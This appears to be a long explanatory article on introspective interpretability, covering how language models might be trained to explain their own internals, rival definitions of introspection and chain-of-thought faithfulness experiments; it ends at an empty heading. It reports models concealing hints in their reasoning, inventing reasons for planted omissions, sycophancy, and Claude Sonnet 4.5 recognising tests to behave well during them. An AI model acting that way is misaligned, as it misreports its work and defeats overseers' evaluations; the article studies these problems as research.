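# Training language models to explain their own internals: introspection as a route to interpretability

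## Model internals and the two ways of asking about them

Interpretability is AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it now concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers write the training procedure, but training itself produces the rules the model follows. These rules are encoded in billions of numbers, so nobody can simply read them off.

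A researcher who wants to know why a model gave an answer can measure what happens inside the model and alter parts of it to see what changes. This is called reverse-engineering, or mechanistic interpretability. The researcher can also ask the model. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. The user can already ask why and get a fluent reply, but the reply may have little to do with what produced the diagnosis. Li and others propose training models so that their explanations match the internal processes that produce their answers.

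### From text to the next token

A language model reads text as tokens (words, pieces of words and special characters) and produces one new token at a time. The models discussed here all use a design called the transformer, which starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the list has about 4,000 entries. This model has eight billion weights, and outside researchers like it because they can download it.

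These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that the list for "it" can pick up information about the noun three words earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the list at each position. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation, written h(ℓ, t) for layer ℓ and position t. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. When the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", all its intermediate results are lists of numbers, not sentences.

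The weights, which stay fixed while the model runs, determine what each layer does to the lists. Pretraining sets the weights. The model takes a stretch of real text as input and assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the penalty is −log p. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over a very large amount of text.

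Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it can change a model's behaviour a good deal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) show this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. When they gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball", a sensible guess. When they asked the same thing as a user's question, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which had trained the model not to guess when it acts as an assistant.

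Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Training a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead requires fewer resources. The adapter leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. Training adjusts only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a B and an A of width 8 hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

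### Features, labels and patches

Looking at individual neurons is a poor way to read an activation because most neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in activation space that stand for something describable. The strength of a feature v at a token is the dot product of v with the activation there, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

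A sparse autoencoder finds such directions. It is a separate network trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a very large number of features, h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, with nearly all the weights at zero. One set of these networks for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features per layer, 32 times the number of entries in an activation. If a feature is strongly active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" but inactive on "banana", a reasonable label for it is "city names".

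Writing 131,000 labels per layer by hand is impractical, so language models do it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. A "simulator" model receives a candidate label and a passage of text, and predicts where in the passage the feature should be active. The label whose predictions correlate best with the feature's real activity is chosen. If the feature is active on both "Lima" and "Peru", for example, "place names" will score higher than "city names". The labels are rough. When Li and colleagues ran this test on the existing labels for Llama-3.1-8B's features, the average correlation was about 0.43.

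A label describes when a feature is active, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to intervene, and the standard method is activation patching. For example, researchers might run the model on "Rome is the capital of" and save the activation at "Rome" in some layer. They would then run it on "Paris is the capital of", but replace the activation at "Paris" in the same layer with the saved one. If the output changes from "France" to "Italy", that activation was carrying the identity of the city. If the output doesn't change, the model was using information stored elsewhere by that layer, perhaps because attention had already copied the city's identity to a later position.

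The same method works with features. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that features for Texas were active, although the prompt never mentions Texas. When they suppressed those features and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain unless the model uses the state to find the capital.

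### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers can use these tools to compare what a model does with what it reports. The best-known comparison is also by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how features influence one another as a model calculates 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths to the answer.

One path estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computes only the exact last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The model's answer, 95, is the number near 92 that ends in 5.

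Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model to explain briefly how it had got that answer. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the correct method taught in schools, but it mostly doesn't match what the tracing found. The 6 + 9 step has a counterpart in the exact path, but the carrying does not, and the reply omits the approximate path entirely. They also repeated the tracing on the conversational version of the question and found the same set of features, so the model had not switched to the school method for that version.

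The tracing runs on a simplified replacement for the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say it gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published cases are the successes. The addition example therefore shows that a model can lack access to its own method while fluently describing another, but not how often this happens. Measuring the rate requires an experiment that can run thousands of times.

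### Hints in the prompt

In the addition example, the model answered first and explained later. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer, because each token becomes input for the tokens that follow. It could still leave out what decided the answer.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint towards some option, and keep the cases where the answer moves to that option. The hint changed these answers, so faithful reasoning should mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the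 option in that position on the next question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without ever mentioning the ordering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on newer models explicitly trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

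Those two widely quoted numbers now look less solid. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 exam questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted it. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were blunter, that the model behind the public service may have changed, and that his judge used a looser standard for acknowledgement.

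The results depend more than they should on the choice of judge. Young scored every case twice. For one score, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other came from a search for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three models decided the cases where the search found nothing.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
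|---|---|---|
| The model itself gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the professor's row, nearly every chain of thought uses one of the telltale words, but only about half satisfy a judge that requires the hint to contribute to the reasoning. Either figure could be called the faithfulness rate. Under every judge, six of the 12 models fail to mention the hint in about a fifth or more of the cases where it influenced their answer, and the share varies widely between models. For the other six, the share depends on the judge. It is below 10% by the word search and panel, and 10% to 32% by Claude Sonnet 4.

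Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words that acknowledge the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. That seems too strong, since the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

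*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, against the whole design, that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, since any short account leaves things out. If so, sampling many reasoning texts for the same question should eventually turn up the hint. With 16 samples per question, hints from a professor turned up close to 90% of the time for the small model gemma-3-4b-it, but less than 50% of the time for the other two models. More samples hardly helped for hints in metadata or black squares marking an option. The objection therefore explains only some of the omissions. Even then, an auditor usually has one text to read and cannot tell what the other 15 would have mentioned.

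Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, that tests with planted hints have one known cue and one predefined effect, while the causes of ordinary behaviour are various and unknown in advance. They looked for such causes in real conversations. When asked to explain a script, Google's Gemma-3-27B claimed in 26 of 30 attempts that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. After Karvonen and colleagues renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The original names had misled it, a cause that no experimenter had planted and that a test built on hints would not have found.

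In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models directly why they had answered as they did, which none of these tests involved. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought telling it to leave out an obvious candidate. Einstein, who normally appears in more than 99% of the lists, was mostly left out. They then asked why he was missing. When the inserted reason was mild (pseudo-scientists have misused his name), Qwen3-8B gave it in 14% of its replies, DeepSeek-R1 in 35% and Qwen3-235B in 71%. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, the figures were 1%, 5% and 18%. The usual reply was a made-up reason, such as that the list favoured a diversity of fields.

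These figures are probably somewhat low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question in every sample with a planted sentence, including the 26% to 44% in which DeepSeek-R1 had kept the item on its list and so had no omission to explain. Excluding such samples would change the figures little for the two Qwen models, which nearly always complied.

### Why training on text does not make explanations faithful

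This is not very surprising, given the training. The penalty −log p depends only on the text. Many people online explain how they add two-digit numbers, and they describe carrying the one. A model that answers "how did you get that?" with the same description is predicting such text well, and no term in the penalty compares the description with the model's own activations. Lindsey and colleagues also argue that the model learns to explain by simulating the explanations in its training data, and learns to add by a different process, which produced the two paths. Fine-tuning on human ratings does not obviously help, because raters cannot see the activations and can only reward explanations that sound right.

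Barez and colleagues stress another difficulty, which is that a transformer does many things at once, while an explanation presents them one sentence at a time. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the fact, recognise a line of the multiplication table and compute the quotient, all in parallel, but a short account will mention only one of these. One route can also produce the answer when another is removed. In one of their examples, someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's written derivation of √144, and the model still answers 12, so the answer did not depend on that step, even though the step was correct.

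But training can affect faithfulness. Barez and colleagues also report a comparison by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company. In Young's experiment, two models with 32 billion weights each, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, scored 81% and 56%. Something in how developers train these models changes these rates, apparently without anyone intending it.

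Li and colleagues ask what happens when someone trains a model to explain its own internals. A patching experiment might show that swapping a particular activation changes the model's output from "France" to "Italy". That result can serve as the correct answer to a plain-language question about the model, and one can fine-tune the model on tens of thousands of such questions and answers. The model might then learn to report what goes on inside it, or it might learn only to make good guesses about models of its kind, as a well-informed outsider could.

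## What counts as a model explaining its own internals

Anyone who trains a model to explain itself needs a way to tell a real report from a good guess. Li proposes a definition of introspection specifically for interpretability, because psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers already use the term in many senses. Under her definition, a model is introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency" between its self-explanations and its behaviour or internal mechanisms, with each word of the phrase adding a requirement.

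Her example is the model that diagnoses acid reflux. Suppose the user has mentioned reflux as a possibility, the clinical evidence supports a different diagnosis, and the model tends to adopt whatever diagnosis a user suggests. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. The user then asks why the model chose reflux.

### Self-consistency

Self-consistency requires the model to describe itself accurately. According to Li, the sycophantic model should report something like "My diagnosis is being influenced by the user's suggested answer." A paragraph about the patient's heartburn would not meet this requirement, even if every symptom in it were real, because the symptoms did not determine the diagnosis.

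That sentence is a report about behaviour. Such reports can concern the exact words a model will produce, a pattern across many of its outputs, or how its output changes with the input. A tester can check this one by deleting the user's suggestion and running the model again to see whether the diagnosis changes.

A report about mechanism concerns features, weights or circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together). The medical model might report that the layer-15 activation at the word "reflux" in the user's message carries the suggestion to the diagnosis. A researcher could test this by patching in the activation from a prompt in which the user suggested an ulcer. If the report is correct, the model should then diagnose an ulcer. Deleting the suggestion from the message would not test the claim about the activation.

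A model can describe its behaviour correctly but be wrong about the mechanism that produces it. Claude 3.5 Haiku could presumably have predicted its answer to 36 + 59, even though its explanation, that it carried the 1, was mostly false. Reports about mechanism are also harder to check. Anyone who can run the model can test a claim about its behaviour, but a claim about its mechanism has to be compared with the output of another interpretability tool. Even if a model perfectly reproduces a feature's existing label, that label may be only roughly accurate.

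### Causality

A model's report about itself can be accurate by luck. If developers trained a medical model to add "your suggestion may have influenced me" to every diagnosis, the sentence would be true in the sycophantic cases but would not help the user identify them. Li therefore wants the report and the behaviour to change together. If further training makes the model less sycophantic, its explanations should stop citing the user's suggestion. Conversely, if developers train the model only to say that it relies on clinically relevant symptoms and ignores user suggestions, its diagnoses should become less sycophantic.

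Li also asks for the converse, that changing a model's explanations should change its behaviour. This is an unusual requirement, since reports aren't normally expected to change what they describe. Li's reasons are that developers could then correct a model by correcting its self-description, and that it would push models towards mechanisms people can describe. Those are good reasons to train for it, but this half of the requirement is better read as a training goal, because explanations that follow a model's behaviour would be faithful even if changing them had no effect on that behaviour. Training on self-descriptions alone could also produce a model that describes itself as ignoring suggestions but still follows them.

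Samuel Marks, who commented on drafts of the essay, objected that training may break the reporting mechanism instead of changing the report. Suppose the medical model used to report its sycophancy accurately, and further training removed the sycophancy but also damaged the reporting mechanism. The model would keep attributing its answers to the user's suggestion. It would fail a test of causality, although its earlier reports had depended on its actual sycophancy.

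Li concedes most of this. She agrees that a model can count as introspective even if its reports don't survive every kind of training, and that enforcing such robustness in general may be impossible. She still considers robustness desirable, since developers want explanations that reveal unintended effects of training, such as a new reliance on spurious cues. She suggests training only weights that play no part in introspection as one possible remedy. This requires knowing which weights those are, and she lists how introspection works inside a model among the open problems. The concession is also serious because developers will most want to question a model just after they have changed it, which is when the mechanism is most likely to have broken.

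Even when a model's report and behaviour change together, one may not depend on the other. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes how an intervention can change the report without acting through the state the report is about. For example, fine-tuning the medical model on conversations in which a doctor disregards a patient's guess and says so might make the model less sycophantic and, separately, teach it to claim independence. If the sycophancy later returned, the claim would stay. To rule this out, a tester needs an intervention that changes the internal state and could lead to an accurate report only through that state. Fine-tuning is poorly suited to this because it changes many things at once. Altering a single activation while the model runs is better, and it also avoids Marks's problem because the weights don't change.

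### Privileged access

A person knows that she is hungry without watching what she does, while a friend has to infer it from her behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain what philosophers mean by privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that differs from how others know them. Li turns the idea into a contest between two models. Call the target model M1 and the rival M2, and write C(M → M1) for the causal self-consistency of M's explanations of M1. Then M1 has privileged access to itself if

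C(M1 → M1) > C(M2 → M1)

when both models receive equal amounts of training and of computation at the time of answering, and M2 can see M1's inputs and outputs.

The result depends on the choice of M2. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a model must learn about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with any process that uses no more computation. A model that beats another language model would still fail this standard if a simple statistical classifier did better. This is plausible because *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that classifiers which saw only the input could match models at predicting labels taken from the models' own activations.

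The medical example may fail the contest, because an outsider who can see both the user's suggestion and the diagnosis has a fair chance of guessing the connection. The closest experiment is in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). Llama 70B learned to predict its own sycophantic behaviour, such as switching its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o learned to predict Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy.

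So the warning that the user most needs to hear could be accurate and causal without being privileged, and it would be equally useful coming from another model. Privileged access matters when deciding whether to train the medical model to explain itself or to train a second model to explain it. Li requires it because a model with such access could reveal failures that an outsider with the same resources would miss, and because comparing the two shows whether the model relies on something internal or on correlations that anyone could learn. The evidence is more favourable for reports about mechanism, where Li and colleagues found signs of an advantage in all three tasks they tried.

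### Lindsey's four criteria

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state. Li explains in a footnote how her criteria relate to his.

Accuracy requires the description to be correct, and grounding requires it to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) shows how researchers measure both. They alter the activations at one position in a text, or at none, and ask the model which position they altered. They know the correct answer because they made the change, and the model cannot infer it from the visible text, which is the same either way.

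Internality requires the state to influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. A model might infer from its last few strange replies that a user has manipulated it. Lindsey considers this ability useful but does not count it, because anyone reading the replies could draw the same conclusion.

The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register internally that it is in a certain state before it describes that state. Lindsey motivates this with a thought experiment in which researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The question leads the model to begin with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence is accurate and depends on the internal state, which influences it through a route inside the model. But the model does not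 recognise the state before producing the word. In his experiments, Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. An impulse to say "love" does not lead directly to the answer "yes", so the model needs a further step. He regards this as only indirect evidence of metacognitive representations.

Li's self-consistency corresponds to accuracy, and her causality to grounding. She replaces internality with privileged access, which she calls one measurable test for it. Either can occur without the other. Llama 70B predicted its own sycophancy without writing any reasoning, so the process was internal, but the model had no advantage over GPT-4o. A model that writes out its reasoning first can have an advantage even though part of the process is external.

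She drops metacognitive representation because, she writes, it has no obvious immediate benefit for interpretability, though it may be a precondition for introspection in a broader sense. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, require a second-order representation, meaning an internal state that is about another internal state, as in "my answer was a guess". A model reads its own activations to produce every output, and nobody calls it introspection when a model does so to classify the sentiment of a text. Accurate reports do not establish a second-order representation either. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's overall size exceeds some threshold could detect interventions reliably without one.

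That rule would be useful to an auditor. Li is right that a second-order representation behind a report doesn't help an auditor who already knows the report is accurate and grounded. Singh and colleagues also admit that they have no direct test for such representations, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. But auditors want to rely on reports that nobody has checked, so it matters what produces them. The threshold rule would miss a small alteration and raise a false alarm over a harmless text that caused large activations. Li also hopes that models will combine introspective skills to answer questions they weren't trained on. There is less reason to expect this if a model has a separate narrow circuit for each kind of question, which Lindsey considers the most prosaic explanation of his own results.

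### Knowledge that training data cannot supply

Binder and colleagues define introspection as acquiring knowledge that comes from internal states and is neither contained in the training data nor derived from it. In their working version, a model M1 knows a fact F by introspection if M1 reports F correctly when asked and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not.

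They illustrate it with simple facts. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" does not qualify as introspective knowledge, since many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably doesn't either, because the developer likely put that into the training data or the prompt. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" qualifies depends on the training data. If the data included many corrections of the model's multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion from them, but if it included none, the knowledge could be introspective. Only the developer could give M2 the full training data of GPT-4o, so in the experiments they gave M2 examples of M1's behaviour instead, assuming these would work about as well.

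Lindsey finds this definition too weak, because M1 could meet it by writing an answer, reading it and drawing conclusions from it. He also thinks introspection should mean access to the model's present states, while this definition concerns facts about the model, such as how it would respond to some prompt. He would call knowledge of such facts self-modelling or self-knowledge. Both kinds of knowledge are useful for interpretability. For example, a hospital wants to know whether the model generally yields to suggestions and whether it did so with this patient.

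### Four hard cases

The three definitions agree on easy cases but not on harder ones. The table shows how each definition classifies the cases, with self-simulation split into written and silent versions.

| Report | Li | Lindsey | Binder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a transformer", learned in training | No | No | No |
| The model writes its answer, rereads it and describes it | No | No | Yes by the wording, but the experiments exclude it |
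| The model works out its answer silently and reports a property of it | Depends on what the rival may do | No, this is self-modelling | Yes |
| Stimulation produces "I am thinking about love" | Yes | No | Yes by the wording |
| The model needs some written reasoning before it can report | Yes, if a rival cannot get the report from the reasoning | No, if the influence runs through the text | Left for later work |

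Lindsey gives the example of a model saying that it is a transformer, and rejects it because the statement lacks grounding. The model says this because its developers trained it to, not because it inspected its own architecture. The other definitions also reject the example, because another model given the same training would say the same thing.

Self-simulation is the hardest of the four. Binder and colleagues ask a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". They suspect that, before writing anything, the model computes its continuation ("Fuji") and then picks out the second character ("u"). A commenter on the post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* argued that this is not introspection. He said fine-tuning had taught the model to ignore the words "if you were asked" and answer an ordinary two-step question,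 much as it can name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". Binder, Chua and colleagues replied that any capable model can work out who the president's mother is, whereas a second model trained on the first model's answers still predicts the first model poorly. They added that simulation can teach a model something about itself, for instance that it would have chosen the more wealth-seeking option. The two sides largely agree about what the model may be doing but disagree about whether to call it introspection.

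Li's definition is ambiguous here. She says that a model simulating itself and observing the result does not count as privileged access, because M2 could run the same simulations of M1. If M2 may run M1 during the test, it can obtain "Fuji", read off the "u" and beat M1 in nearly every such comparison, so no model would have privileged access to its short answers. But she also cites early results on behaviour as evidence of privileged access, so she seems to have in mind a weaker M2 that learns from past inputs and outputs. The ambiguity matters less for mechanism, because even an M2 that can run M1 cannot tell from its answer which activation carried the user's suggestion.

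Whether the "love" case counts depends on the missing criterion. The report is accurate, it would change if researchers stimulated other neurons, and a rival that saw only the conversation could not know about the stimulation. That satisfies Li's definition, and it should probably be enough for an auditor, because a model that reports its internal state on request gives the auditor the information whether or not it recognised the state first.

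A model may need some written reasoning to describe what its late layers compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so whatever layer 30 computes can pass through only two more before the model has to pick a token, which may be too few to turn it into a description. Writing a token lets the computation continue from the first layer. Li therefore allows a small amount of chain of thought, provided that another model could not reconstruct the explanation from that text alone. If the medical model writes "the user mentioned reflux, and that is weighing on my answer" and then reports that the suggestion influenced it, another model could draw the same conclusion from the text, so the report does not count as privileged. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses a stricter definition of introspection, as latent reasoning (reasoning without written text) about the model's own policy, meaning its tendencies to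 respond in certain ways.

### Lightweight accounts and what they leave out

Some philosophers think that definitions of this kind are far too permissive. They mainly criticize the "lightweight" conception in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025), which counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. The report need not be immediate, and the model needs no sense of itself. The paper's test case is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. A model wrote a text, considered how predictable it was and correctly concluded that its temperature was low.

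In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova compares this to a person who writes a paragraph about elephants, rereads it, finds it muddled and concludes that she must have been anxious. The writer may be right, and her anxiety may have caused the muddle, but she reached her conclusion by interpreting a text, as anyone else could have done. Zakharova gives three arguments against lightweight accounts and considers each one sufficient.

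She first argues that introspection needs a subject that persists while it introspects, and that a chatbot has only a written record of the conversation, which it processes afresh at each step. For interpretability, persistence matters only in that the same model must make the diagnosis and explain it. That condition fails if a company updates its service between the diagnosis and the explanation, but an auditor can deal with this by recording the version. A related proposal, *Introspection in LLMs*, requires the model to ascribe the state to itself, so a thought like "many people would say yes" does not count. This is closer to an auditor's concern, since a model can learn what usually influences diagnoses without learning what influenced its own.

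Zakharova's next argument concerns mistaken identity. Someone who feels hungry cannot sensibly wonder whether she or somebody else is hungry, but a model that infers a temperature from a text can be wrong about whose text it is. If a user pastes in another system's diagnosis as though the medical model had written it, a model that explains diagnoses by reading them will explain that one just as fluently, and its account of the causes will be false. Privileged access is meant to exclude such explanations. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own temperature better than that of other models, and Song and colleagues found no advantage when they made that comparison. Li requires only that the model do better than its rival. Zakharova requires that this kind of error be impossible, which is stricter than an auditor needs, since an auditor can work with a low error rate.

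Finally, Zakharova argues that lightweight accounts cannot distinguish introspection from ordinary self-monitoring. She describes a heating system whose thermostats track the temperature of each room, adjust one another and send updates to the owner's phone. The system monitors and reports its states and uses them to control its behaviour, but it plainly does not introspect. Li's definition would probably exclude it too, because an outsider with the same temperature readings could send the same updates. Even if the system did qualify, that would not matter to its owner, who wanted to know the room temperatures.

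Zakharova is concerned about what people infer from the word "introspection", above all about consciousness. Li does not claim that her kind of introspection implies any other kind. The word can also mislead people in interpretability. A hospital that buys an "introspective" model may expect it to explain any diagnosis, even though the developer has tested it on only one type of question about a few of its layers.

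## The case for self-explanation against reverse-engineering

A hospital that wants to know how a model reached a diagnosis doesn't have to train the model to explain itself. It could pay researchers to trace the computation, or it could simply read the model's chain of thought. Li argues that self-explanation could strike a better balance between cost and faithfulness than either. Her argument rests on four premises:

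1. Reverse-engineering produces faithful explanations, but it takes so much expert labour that it is hard to apply to the largest models.
2. A chain of thought is cheap and anyone can read it, but nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the answer.
3. Models trained to produce explanations can cover far more than human experts can, at some cost in faithfulness.
4. A model that explains itself has an advantage over an outside explainer with the same resources.

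If all four are true, self-explanation is the most faithful of the methods cheap enough to use widely.

Li compares the methods on two axes, scalability and faithfulness. Complete reverse-engineering is at the faithful end and chain of thought is at the scalable end. Automated methods, such as language models that write feature labels, fall in between. They save human labour, but Li points out that the tools they automate still limit their speed, and that an AI agent often takes over the same search a person used to do. Trained explainers are more scalable still. Li adds a further axis for how much access they have to the target's internals. A sparse autoencoder is at the extrospective end because it is designed differently from the target and learns differently. Explainers that share the target's architecture or starting weights come next, and a model that can draw on all its own internals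 is at the introspective end.

### What reverse-engineering costs and covers

The most detailed figures on how much time reverse-engineering takes are for attribution graphs, which show which features influenced which others on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used them to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They report that a trained researcher can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it can take longer. In its summary of the work, Anthropic estimates a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. About three-quarters of the prompts gave no satisfying insight, so a successful explanation takes longer on average than these figures suggest. That is a reasonable amount of time for a research result, but a hospital might want to check hundreds of diagnoses a day, each based on several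 pages of notes.

Each graph also leaves things out. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Whatever the simplified replacement model fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss the computation that matters for safety. They would count finding no signs of danger in a model as only weak evidence that it was safe.

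Non-experts can now do some of the work of reverse-engineering. Anthropic released its graph-making software in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and anyone with a web browser can now generate a graph for certain open-weight models. Reading a graph still takes skill, however. Lindsey and colleagues say their interface takes some time to learn and the raw graphs are not particularly useful without it.

Li's map also overstates how faithful reverse-engineering is. Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses that they must then test on Claude itself. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) likewise argues that, across the field, current methods approximate faithfulness but nothing in their structure enforces it. The advantage of reverse-engineering is instead that researchers can test its claims directly, as Lindsey and colleagues did by swapping the Texas and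 California features.

### The pragmatic and ambitious visions

In late 2025, researchers disagreed publicly about whether complete reverse-engineering was still worth pursuing. Neel Nanda and the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from it. They were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own. They wrote that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, such as large models using tools and reasoning at length. They also cited self-repair. When researchers disable one component of a model, other components may compensate, so the experiment does not show what the disabled component normally does.

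The team's experience with sparse autoencoders contributed to the decision. The team spent much of 2024 on them and expected, among other things, that a classifier built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. The autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

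The team's main example of the pragmatic approach is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in activation space that represented this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. They understood little of what else was happening in the model. The direction that worked best came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

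Nanda and his colleagues therefore want researchers to measure progress on "proxy tasks", such as extracting a hidden goal from a model, and to try the simplest methods before inventing new ones. By this standard, a self-explaining model that reproduces feature labels accurately would still have to beat prompting, simple classifiers and reading the chain of thought at a task that auditors need done.

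Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, which may mislead, while a debugger quickly exposes assumptions the programmer did not know she was making. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Researchers who understand why a fix works can tell when it should no longer work.

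As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model picks the right name to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and they did not try to explain the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and one can often understand such a circuit fully within a day. But they trained new models from scratch to have few connections, so they have not explained an existing model this way. Gao also says that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding that he and others can devise. One of his goals is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from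 2018.

One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable even for a single question, since answering it with certainty means ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model. Another defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic tools are limited because developers who train a model against a warning signal also teach it to avoid triggering the signal. By 2026, the two visions had become separate branches of the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey co-written by Li, counts six research orientations, including pragmatic, ambitious and introspective interpretability.

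Li's essay of February 2026 also responds to this dispute. She says the pressure on interpretability researchers to "prove useful" has divided them, and she offers self-explanation as a way to be useful. However, the difficulty of complete reverse-engineering does not by itself favour her proposal. The Sonnet 4.5 audit needed neither complete understanding nor a self-explaining model. Targeted tools like those it used require few resources and compete with self-explanation, but a choice between full reverse-engineering and chain of thought leaves them out.

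### Chain-of-thought monitoring in 2026

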